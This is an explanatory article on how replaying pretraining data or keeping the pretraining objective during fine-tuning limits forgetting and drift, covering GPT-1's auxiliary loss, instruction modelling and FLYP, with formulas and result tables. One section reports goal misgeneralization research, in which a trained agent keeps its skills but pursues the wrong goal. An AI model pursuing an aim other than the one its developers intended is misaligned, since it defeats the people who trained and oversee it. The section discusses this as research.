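# Mixing pretraining data and pretraining objectives into fine-tuning to limit drift

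## What fine-tuning changes and how pretraining can be brought back into it

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, they train a neural network on a very large and varied collection of text, mostly from the web, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. During fine-tuning, they continue training from the pretrained weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. They use a much smaller dataset with a particular purpose, such as following instructions or answering questions about one company's documents. Models that handle images and text together go through the same two stages with different data.

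Fine-tuning tends to make a model better at the new task and can make it worse at other things. Drift means any change in weights or behavior during fine-tuning that the new task does not require. Forgetting means the loss of earlier ability, which researchers measure as a rise in pretraining loss or a fall in benchmark scores. One family of remedies keeps the pretraining objective during fine-tuning or mixes in some of the pretraining data. Mixing in the data is called replay, or rehearsal in older papers.

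### Why narrow data can erase unrelated abilities

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts. In next-token prediction, the loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, write the pretraining loss as an average over the pretraining data,

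$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}[\ell(x, \theta)],$$

where θ stands for the weights and ℓ for the next-token loss on a text x. Their fine-tuning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}$, is the same formula with the small dataset in place of the large one.

Training lowers a loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights the other way:

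$$\theta_{i+1} = \theta_i - \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}(\theta_i).$$

A small fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the pretraining loss by roughly $-\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}}$. The step lowers both losses when the two gradients point in similar directions, but raises the pretraining loss when they conflict. If the fine-tuning data never exercise the ability that suffered, later gradients carry no information about the damage.

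*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit on how much one fine-tuning step can raise the loss on old tasks. Under standard smoothness assumptions, the increase is at most $C_1 \eta \sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2 \eta^2 \mathcal{L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The risk is greatest early on, when the model is still poor at the new task, because bad predictions produce large gradients that move the weights far. The paper does not argue that actual forgetting comes close to this limit.

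Fine-tuning can do harm even without overwriting. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyze a model with a pretrained feature extractor and a final layer, the head, that turns features into answers. To illustrate their point with made-up numbers, suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has supplied one good feature, x₁ + x₂, which the head only needs to multiply by 2. Suppose also that x₂ is zero in every fine-tuning example.

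Linear probing, which freezes the feature and trains only the head, finds the multiplier 2 and is correct on all inputs. Full fine-tuning from a multiplier of zero updates both at once. With very small steps, it ends at a multiplier of about 1.25 and a feature of about 1.6x₁ + x₂, which fits all the training data because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. But for inputs along x₂, the model outputs 1.25x₂ instead of 2x₂. The feature's x₂ coefficient has not changed, but the output is wrong because the head adapted to the change in the x₁ coefficient. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks and show that stopping training early does not fix the problem.

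Researchers disagree somewhat about the underlying cause of forgetting. Bethune and colleagues suspect limited capacity, at least in small models, which have to divide a fixed number of weights between old and new material. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) starts from the finding that longer pretraining makes later forgetting worse, and looks for the explanation in the path that optimization takes. If capacity is the limit, protecting old abilities must reduce performance on the new task, whereas if the path is the cause, a better one could preserve both. By shrinking the learning rate on high-loss batches, Prashant and colleagues taught a four-billion-parameter model new facts about as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, with almost no average decline on four general benchmarks. The model therefore had room for both, which favors the second explanation at that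 scale.

### Catastrophic forgetting and the origin of replay

The problem is older than language models. Connectionist researchers, who used neural networks to model human memory, ran into it at the end of the 1980s. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of that work, describes the experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen that made the problem famous. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums had dropped to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

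People also lose old associations when they learn competing ones, but gradually. Networks can lose them suddenly, which is why the effect is called catastrophic forgetting. French attributes the forgetting to storing every pattern in the same weights, which lets a network generalize but also lets new patterns disturb old ones. A network that seems to have lost everything can sometimes relearn the old material very quickly, which suggests that some of it can remain even when the test score is zero.

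The most direct remedy for forgetting is to keep training on old items while the network learns new ones, which Anthony Robins examined in a 1995 paper, *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal*. For cases where the old items are gone, Robins proposed feeding the network random inputs before the new training, recording its outputs, and training on those pairs in place of the old items. French's review describes a parallel in rats. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, were no faster at returning to 40 than they had been at learning 8, but rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them quickly.

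Pretraining only partly protects language models from forgetting during fine-tuning. In early work, Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington found that, in domains with a lot of internal structure, pretraining a network on a random sample eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning, because new items were then similar enough to old ones not to disrupt them. Bethune and colleagues find that language models forget most when the fine-tuning text is very different from the pretraining text, as with mathematics exercises, and forget less with Wikipedia.

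Replay today differs slightly from Robins's version. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, point out that web text is so plentiful that nobody needs to reuse examples the model has already seen, so they draw fresh samples from the same source. The replay fraction is the share of fine-tuning examples or steps that use such data. At a replay fraction ρ, training needs 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same amount of non-replay data, so a fraction of one half doubles the number of steps.

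### The objective and the data

Pretraining consists of an objective and a body of data, and a developer can bring back either. Keeping the objective means applying the pretraining loss to the new data. Bringing back the data normally brings the objective along too, because raw web text has no labels or rewards and the obvious thing to do with it is to predict the next token. (An exception is to run old inputs through the model with a KL penalty, a cost on how far its output probabilities move from those of a reference model.)

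Bethune and colleagues make the connection between replay and the objective explicit. For each training example, their procedure picks pretraining text with probability p and fine-tuning text otherwise. The average loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mix}} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}.$$

Mixing in pretraining data is thus equivalent to adding the pretraining loss as a second term. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}$ now also updates the weights, with a strength set by p, and opposes the fine-tuning gradient where the two conflict.

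The main methods differ in which data the pretraining objective runs on, and in whether some other objective drives the new task.

| | A different objective drives the new task | The pretraining objective does all the work |
|---|---|---|
| **New data only** | Auxiliary language-modeling loss, as in GPT-1: next-token prediction on the task's own text, added to the task loss | FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"): an image-text model learns from labeled images through its original contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart |
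| **Pretraining data mixed in** | PPO-ptx: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), plus a term that raises the likelihood of pretraining text | Replay during next-token fine-tuning |

Replay also works alongside other task losses, so its place in the table is the typical one and not the only one.

Bethune and colleagues use the pretraining objective throughout fine-tuning, and without replayed pretraining data their models still forget, the smaller ones badly. So the pretraining objective on its own is not enough to stop a language model from forgetting what the new data leave out. It may still help the model generalize on the new task, which is a separate matter from forgetting.

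### Three yardsticks that can disagree

Pretraining loss is the most direct measure of forgetting. It detects small changes, but because it is an average over all kinds of text, it does not show which ability was lost. Benchmark scores, such as accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions from many school and professional subjects, are easier to interpret. The third measure is accuracy on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source than the fine-tuning data. Test data from the same source are in-distribution (ID). Kumar and colleagues describe an image classifier, fine-tuned on the photo collection CIFAR-10, that correctly classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 images but only 82% of images from STL, another collection.

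OOD accuracy in this sense measures how well the model does the new task on unfamiliar inputs, whereas forgetting is a decline in old abilities. Usage varies, however, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* defines catastrophic forgetting as a much higher loss on OOD tasks after fine-tuning than before.

Fine-tuning can damage different abilities in different models, and an average score can hide the difference. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on facts about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about those authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its MMLU score fell by 19.6 points. Llama-3-8B learned the same facts about as well and lost only 3.6 points on MMLU, but it lost 21.7 points on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen3-4B lost 9.6 points and Llama-3-8B lost 9.0.

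Averages within a single benchmark have a similar weakness, because new correct answers can cancel out lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore counts individual questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic drift that degrades behavior, including changes in robustness and default habits. In their tests on models of up to 80 billion parameters, instruction fine-tuning caused the strongest relative drift, and training on human preferences sometimes recovered part of what the models had lost in earlier stages.

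In-distribution (ID) accuracy is also a poor guide to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Across ten pairs of image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy than linear probing (85% vs. 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% vs. 66%). Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a wider gap in an artificial setting. They pretrained 278 small models on geometric facts about cities, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one to compute angles among cities within the same part of the world. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and after fine-tuning the median model reached 89% accuracy on new ID problems. On problems that combined cities from the Americas with cities elsewhere, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. These losses were measured before fine-tuning, so the result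 does not concern forgetting, but it shows that a good pretraining loss and good ID accuracy together do not determine OOD accuracy.

### When skill survives and the aim does not

Some failures outside the training distribution involve no loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines its title term as a model keeping its capabilities in a new setting but using them to pursue the wrong goal, even though its training feedback was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right end. When the coin was moved, the agent still dodged every obstacle on its way to the right and generally ignored the coin. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, so the reward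 did not distinguish the two goals.

The case for preserving pretrained generalization starts from the fact that fine-tuning data often fit several aims. Anthropic gives this as a reason why training on demonstrations of good behavior can fail to generalize. Which aim the model learns depends on the tendencies it already has, and most of a language model's tendencies come from pretraining. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a model that still generalizes much as it did after pretraining might extend a few examples of helpful conduct roughly as a reader of human text would. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) suggests a related framing, in which preventing misaligned generalization amounts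 to preventing the catastrophic forgetting of alignment.

Results from CoinRun lend this some support. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, so a small share of broader data can settle an ambiguity. But those levels separated the two aims directly, and a random sample of web text may contain nothing relevant to the ambiguity. Azarbal and colleagues also doubt that preserving alignment is the same kind of problem as preserving performance on a narrow task. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) raises the possibility that measures that improve ordinary generalization could make goal misgeneralization worse, because a model that understands its surroundings better is also better at pursuing the wrong aim.

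## Adding a language-modeling loss to supervised fine-tuning

The simplest way to keep the pretraining objective is to add an auxiliary language-modeling loss, which trains the model to keep predicting the task's text while it learns the new task. This requires no pretraining data, and it adds little computation because the model has to process the task text anyway.

### The GPT-1 recipe

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, used such a loss. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained a 12-layer network on more than 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it on labeled datasets, for instance to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset they added a new head, which reads the network's activations at the last token and gives a probability for each possible label. For a labeled dataset C of texts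 $x_1, \dots, x_m$ with labels $y$, the task loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} = -\sum_{(x,y) \in C} \log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_m).$$

The auxiliary loss covers the same texts and ignores the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} = -\sum_{x \in C} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Fine-tuning minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$, with $\lambda = 0.5$. It computes both losses on the labeled fine-tuning dataset $C$, so it keeps the pretraining objective but, unlike replay, doesn't reuse the books the model was pretrained on.

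In this example, the sentence "The ending feels rushed" has the label "negative", and each word counts as one token. The terms below use made-up probabilities.

| What the model predicts | What it has read | Probability | Loss | Which loss it enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | start marker | 0.10 | 2.30 | language modeling |
| ending | The | 0.01 | 4.61 | language modeling |
| feels | The ending | 0.05 | 3.00 | language modeling |
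| rushed | The ending feels | 0.02 | 3.91 | language modeling |
| label: negative | the whole sentence | 0.80 | 0.22 | task |

The losses on the four words sum to 13.82. Multiplying by λ = 0.5 gives 6.91, and the label adds 0.22. Many implementations average over the tokens instead of summing, but the words would still contribute 1.73. A large loss does not always have a large gradient, but the imbalance helps explain why later papers used much smaller weights.

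### What the ablation found

Radford and colleagues write that the auxiliary loss improved generalization and sped up convergence. They also ran an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed. The table orders their eight datasets, all from the GLUE collection of language tasks, by approximate number of training examples.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | With auxiliary loss | Without | Difference |
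|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | inference | 2,500 | 56.0 | 54.4 | +1.6 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 3,700 | 82.3 | 84.9 | −2.6 |
| STS-B | similarity | 5,700 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −1.2 |
| CoLA | grammaticality | 8,500 | 45.4 | 47.9 | −2.5 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 67,000 | 91.3 | 92.0 | −0.7 |
| QNLI | inference | over 100,000 | 88.1 | 86.9 | +1.2 |
| QQP | paraphrase | 364,000 | 70.3 | 69.8 | +0.5 |
| MNLI | inference | 393,000 | 81.8 | 81.1 | +0.7 |
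| **Average** | | | **74.7** | **75.0** | **−0.3** |

The average score was slightly higher without the auxiliary loss, so the ablation does not support the general claim that it helps. Radford and colleagues conclude that larger datasets benefit and smaller ones do not. With the loss, scores rose on the three largest datasets and fell on four of the other five, but the biggest gain was on RTE, the smallest dataset.

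The type of task might matter more than the size of the dataset, since scores improved on all three inference datasets, including RTE. Eight datasets are too few to separate the two explanations. The differences are also small, and the paper gives only one score for each setting, without showing how much scores vary between runs. The ablation also doesn't test for forgetting, which would have required measuring the fine-tuned models' loss on the books.

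### Smaller weights and decaying weights

Chronopoulou, Baziotis and Potamianos (2019), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Transfer Learning from Pretrained Language Models*, reduced the auxiliary loss during training. They pretrained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, on 20 million English tweets. Then they added new layers for classification and minimized

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}},$$

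where γ decayed exponentially from 0.2 to 0.1 over the course of training. The new layers start from random weights, so at first they send noisy gradients back into the pretrained part of the network. A higher γ early on is meant to steady the pretrained features until the new layers have learned something. Kumar and colleagues later analyzed much the same danger in their work on distorted features.

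The auxiliary loss raised the average F1 over five runs (an accuracy score that balances missed cases against false alarms) on all five test datasets. The largest gain, from 48.5 to 55.8, was on the smallest dataset, 1,995 forum posts labeled for sarcasm. The largest dataset, with about 62,000 tweets, gained 3.9 points, and the other three gained between 2.6 and 3.2. This is nearly the opposite of the trend in GPT-1, where the auxiliary loss helped more on larger datasets.

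The difference may come from how badly the classifier did without the auxiliary loss. On the sarcasm posts, a simple model that only counts words scored 60.9, higher than every version of the pretrained network. Chronopoulou and colleagues suspect that plain fine-tuning overfitted quickly there. If so, the auxiliary loss improved a model that was doing badly, and it would help a stronger pretrained model less.

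The evidence for the decay itself is weaker. Exponential decay was not significantly better than linear decay, and results did not depend much on the schedule. Chronopoulou and colleagues say their method reduces catastrophic forgetting, but they infer this from better scores on the new tasks. They do not report how well the fine-tuned models still predicted tweets.

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) applies the idea when there are only a few labeled examples. Its model learned in pretraining to fill in masked words from the context on both sides, so the auxiliary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is the loss on masked words in unlabeled task text. The total is

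$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLM}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the loss on the labels. The weight α is only 0.0001, because the loss on words is typically much larger than the loss on labels.

### Letting the new task set the weights

A common alternative is to train on the task's text first and on its labels afterwards, which is called continued pretraining. Dery, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Should We Be Pre-training?*, argue for doing both at once when the developer already knows which task matters. Their loss is

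$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = w^{*} \mathcal{L}_{T^{*}} + \sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{L}_{T_i}, \qquad w^{*} + \sum_i w_i = 1,$$

where $T^{*}$ is the task of interest, called the end task, and each $T_i$ is an auxiliary task, here predicting masked words in some body of text.

In the simpler version, all the weights are equal. The adaptive version adjusts them during training, raising $w_i$ when the gradient of auxiliary task i points in a similar direction to the gradient of the end task's loss on held-out validation data. At first this rule put nearly all the weight on the end task, since that is the quickest way to make short-term progress. Dery and colleagues fixed this by computing the validation gradient through a separate, freshly trained head.

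They tested the methods on three classification tasks from scientific papers, each with 1,700 to 4,200 labeled examples, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The auxiliary text came from each task's own data.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Continued pretraining, then fine-tuning | Joint, equal weights | Joint, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a citation | 66.0 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
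| Relations in computer science papers | 78.0 | 79.5 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
| Chemical–protein interactions | 82.1 | 82.2 | 84.3 | 84.5 |

Joint training gained between 1.3 and 2.8 points over continued pretraining on the same text, so the timing of the language-modeling loss mattered as well as its presence. Learned weights helped more when the auxiliary text was a mixture of papers from the same field that varied in usefulness. On the citation task, the adaptive version scored 71.2 with less than a thousandth of the field text that continued pretraining needed to reach 72.5. On the chemistry task, however, continued pretraining on all the available text scored 86.5, and no joint method came close with the smaller amount.

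These gains come from small datasets, which again conflicts with the size trend in GPT-1. They are also gains on the end task only. Dery and colleagues write that they would willingly sacrifice performance on the auxiliary tasks, so their results concern generalization rather than forgetting.

### Gains outside the training distribution

Reward models provide better evidence on unfamiliar data. A reward model scores responses according to how much people would like them, and RLHF then trains a language model to earn high scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its word-predicting head with a new head that outputs a score, and train on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, kept the old head next to the new one and minimized

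$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}.$$

The first loss term falls as the preferred response scores further above the rejected one. In the version that proved most stable, the second term falls as the original language-modeling head gives the preferred response more probability. This is very close to the GPT-1 recipe, since the text comes from the same preference data as the labels.

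For a two-billion-parameter model trained on 400,000 preference pairs, Yang and colleagues' method raised accuracy on new pairs from the same source only from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, which tests preferences about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. With a tenth of the data, the gains grew to 2.7 points in distribution and 8.4 on HHH-Alignment. Freezing the pretrained features gave the worst in-distribution results, so the model needed to change. An ensemble of three ordinary reward models came second to Yang and colleagues' method on most of these tests and slightly beat it on one.

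An auxiliary loss may also make a model's confidence more trustworthy. He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to recognize duplicate questions and then gave it Wikipedia passages, for which neither label makes sense. After three passes through the training data, the model's average confidence on these passages was nearly 100%. Before fine-tuning, its confidence about masked words had matched its accuracy fairly well, even on unfamiliar text.

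He and colleagues added a masked-word loss to fine-tuning, and their full method had the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy of the methods they compared, both in and out of distribution. The method also trains the model to imitate its pretrained predictions, penalizes large activations and softens the labels, so the result can't be attributed to the masked-word loss alone. They tried taking the words to predict from the task text and from the pretraining corpus, and expected the corpus to preserve pretrained features better.

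### Counting the loss on instructions

A chat model's answer is text, so the task loss is already next-token prediction. The remaining choice is whether to include the prompt's tokens in the loss. Suppose the prompt is "Is this review positive or negative? The ending feels rushed" and the response is "Negative". In standard instruction tuning, the model takes the whole prompt as input, but the loss is computed only on "Negative" and the marker that ends the response. Including the prompt in the loss would make every word of the question and the review a target again.

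The usual advice is still to exclude prompt tokens from the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that training on them wastes gradient signal and can lead a model to memorize prompts instead of learning to answer them. Practice is less uniform among diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model of about eight billion parameters that is fine-tuned by masking tokens in both prompts and responses, just as in pretraining.

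A single formula covers the options. Writing $p_j$ for prompt tokens and $r_j$ for response tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_j \log P(p_j \mid p_{<j}) + \lambda_r \sum_j \log P(r_j \mid p, r_{<j})\Big],$$

where N counts the tokens whose weight is not zero. Standard instruction tuning sets λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, set both to 1, leaving out only the fixed template tokens that mark who is speaking. They call this instruction modelling.

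On each of seven small instruction datasets, it raised Llama-2-7B's average across 18 standard benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.5 points. In most cases this recovered performance that instruction tuning had lost. The scores below are for tuning on 9,229 examples selected from Dolly, an English-language dataset.

| Benchmark group | Before fine-tuning | Loss on responses only | Loss on instructions and responses |
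|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and knowledge | 63.9 | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| Multilingual tasks | 62.0 | 56.6 | 55.3 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 75.9 | 69.7 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics and code | 13.3 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 38.8 | 32.2 | 36.7 |
| Safety and helpfulness | 42.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| **Mean of 18 tasks** | **49.3** | **45.5** | **48.0** |

Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. After training on about 1,000 examples, instruction modelling gave a higher loss on the training responses (1.45 vs. 1.37) but a lower loss on responses from another dataset (1.17 vs. 1.32). The method helped most when instructions were long, responses short and examples few. A KL penalty kept the benchmark average even higher, at 49.3 on the Dolly data, but at that strength it prevented forgetting by stopping the model from learning much. The model's win rate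 on a test of open-ended answers fell from 2.28% to 0.04%.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight of the prompt in the loss in ten steps from 0 to 1 over 60 training runs. The weight had a statistically significant effect only on a dataset whose responses were about 8% as long as its prompts, where they estimated the best value at 0.24. Small non-zero weights also kept the model closer to its pretrained parameters, but weights above 0.1 moved it further away, so counting the prompt in full doesn't necessarily reduce drift.

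That dataset reverses ordinary examples, so the prompt contains the original answer and the model has to predict the instruction. A loss on those prompts trains the model to write full-length answers, which may explain much of the 20-point improvement on tests of long answers as the weight approached 1. That part of the gain would come from extra training on useful answers and would have little to do with preserving pretraining.

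*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest comparison, covering 525 models trained with different values of λₚ and λᵣ. Averaged over five benchmarks, the standard setting was not the best for any of 15 pairs of model and dataset, and the full loss of Shi and colleagues was the best for only one. The best setting beat the standard one by an average of 6.55% in relative terms.

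Some of that advantage comes from choosing the best setting after seeing the results. Each pair had 35 settings, and the best of 35 will normally beat any one chosen in advance, even if the weights have no effect. On individual benchmarks, a prompt weight of zero was best in 32 of 75 cases, although only 5 of the 35 settings used it. A few gains look too large to be chance, such as a rise from 53 to 64 for Mistral-7B on one dataset. Chatterjee and colleagues also found that higher prompt weights suited datasets with relatively long responses, the opposite of what the two earlier papers found, though they had only three datasets to compare. A developer whose training data has short responses and few examples has reason to try a non-zero prompt weight, but no single value works in general.

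### What task text can and cannot protect

A binary label carries at most one bit of information, and a network can often fit a small set of labels by relying on a few cue words. The auxiliary language-modeling loss trains it to predict every word of the text, so it must also keep features for grammar, topic and tone. The loss therefore acts as a regularizer, discouraging the model from fitting its training data too narrowly.

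Its reach depends on how the gradients line up. To the change that one small step makes in the pretraining loss, the auxiliary loss adds roughly

$$-\eta \lambda\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}.$$

The added language-modeling loss reduces forgetting to the extent that predicting task text and predicting pretraining text require the same changes to the model. These changes may be largely the same for English film reviews and English novels. But film reviews contain no French or computer code, and training a model to predict reviews very well also moves it away from the broader pretraining distribution.

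The earlier example shows both the benefit and the limit of the added loss. In that example, a new head has to turn the feature x₁ + x₂ into 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ never varies in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the model also keeps its old head, which multiplies the feature by 1, and training penalizes that head when its output differs from x₁ + x₂ on the fine-tuning inputs. If the old head is frozen, the feature has to stay as it was. The new head then learns the correct multiplier, 2, and the model gets every input right, including those where x₂ varies.

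In GPT-1, the old head is trained with the rest of the model. In the example, doing this with very small steps gives a feature of about 1.5x₁ + x₂, a new multiplier of 1.34 and an old multiplier of 0.67. For inputs along x₂, the new task's output is 1.34x₂, slightly better than the 1.25x₂ of plain fine-tuning but well short of 2x₂. The old head's output along x₂ has dropped from x₂ to 0.67x₂, even though the auxiliary loss on the training data is zero. Plain fine-tuning would have left that output unchanged but spoiled the old head's output along x₁.

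Real models show a similar but less clear pattern. In the Dolly results, including the instructions in the loss (instruction modelling) restored most of the lost commonsense reasoning but none of the multilingual ability. It scored lower than standard tuning on six of the seven multilingual datasets and matched it on the seventh. Mathematics and code did recover, even though the Dolly examples contain little of either. Some of what instruction tuning appears to erase may therefore be a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of skill.

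Predicting prompts is a more direct test. Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard instruction tuning, which computes no loss on users' prompts, made models worse at predicting them, while giving prompts a non-zero weight in the loss made models better at it. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the same gap in diffusion models, which could in principle reconstruct a missing prompt from its response but aren't trained to do so when fine-tuning masks only responses. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on prior data. By that definition, protecting an ability requires examples that exercise it, and the task's own text contains such examples only by chance.

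## Fine-tuning image-text models with their contrastive pretraining loss

GPT-1's fine-tuning used the pretraining loss alongside a task loss. With a model pretrained on images and their captions, developers can fine-tune with the pretraining loss alone, because a label such as "dog" is easy to turn into a caption. FLYP does this without replaying any pretraining data, so it shows the effect of the pretraining objective by itself.

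### How CLIP learns and classifies

Most of this research uses CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP's image encoder f converts a picture into an embedding (a list of numbers), and its text encoder g converts a caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. The model scales every embedding to length one, so the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

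During pretraining, each batch contains B images from the web and their B captions. Let $s_{ik}$ be the similarity between image i and caption k. The contrastive loss, in the form used by Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right].$$

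The first term trains the model to pick out each image's caption from all the captions in the batch, and the second trains it to pick out each caption's image from all the images. The temperature τ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities.

Suppose a batch has three images, with the made-up similarities below and τ = 0.05.

| | "Our dog on the beach" | "Cat asleep in the sun" | "Fire engine outside the station" |
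|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo of the dog** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Photo of the cat** | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| **Photo of the fire engine** | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Dividing the first row by τ gives 6, 5 and 2, whose exponentials are about 403, 148 and 7. The dog's own caption gets a probability of 403/559, or 0.72, and a loss of 0.33. The other two rows give losses of 0.54 and 0.02. The same calculation down the columns gives losses of 0.38, 0.45 and 0.03, and the six losses average 0.29. Nearly all of the loss comes from the dog and the cat, so the gradient mainly pushes those two pairs apart.

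A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the class whose caption is most similar to the image. The caption embeddings serve as a classification head.

### From labels to captions

Standard fine-tuning discards the text encoder. It puts a linear head on the image encoder, usually starting from the caption embeddings, and trains both with cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the correct label. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, proposed continuing with CLIP's own loss instead. One training step of FLYP goes as follows:

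1. Take a batch of labeled images.
2. For each label, pick a caption template at random and fill in the class name, for instance "a photo of a small dog".
3. Compute the contrastive loss on the resulting pairs, just as in pretraining.
4. Update the weights of both encoders.

After training, the model classifies images as the zero-shot model does, but with the tuned encoders. FLYP adds no new head, so it avoids the feature distortion that Kumar and colleagues analyzed.

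Goyal and colleagues also compared FLYP with LP-FT, Kumar and colleagues' remedy, which starts with linear probing and then fine-tunes the whole image model from there. The other main baseline was L2-SP, a form of weight regularization that penalizes the squared distance from the pretrained weights.

Goyal and colleagues used three large datasets. ImageNet has over a million photos in 1,000 categories, and its five OOD test sets contain newly collected photos, paintings and sculptures, sketches, photos that classifiers tend to get wrong, and objects in unusual positions. iWildCam has pictures of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras, and its OOD images come from other cameras. FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of land and buildings, and its OOD images come from later years and different places. For every method, they chose the training settings by ID validation accuracy and used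 the OOD data only for the final evaluation.

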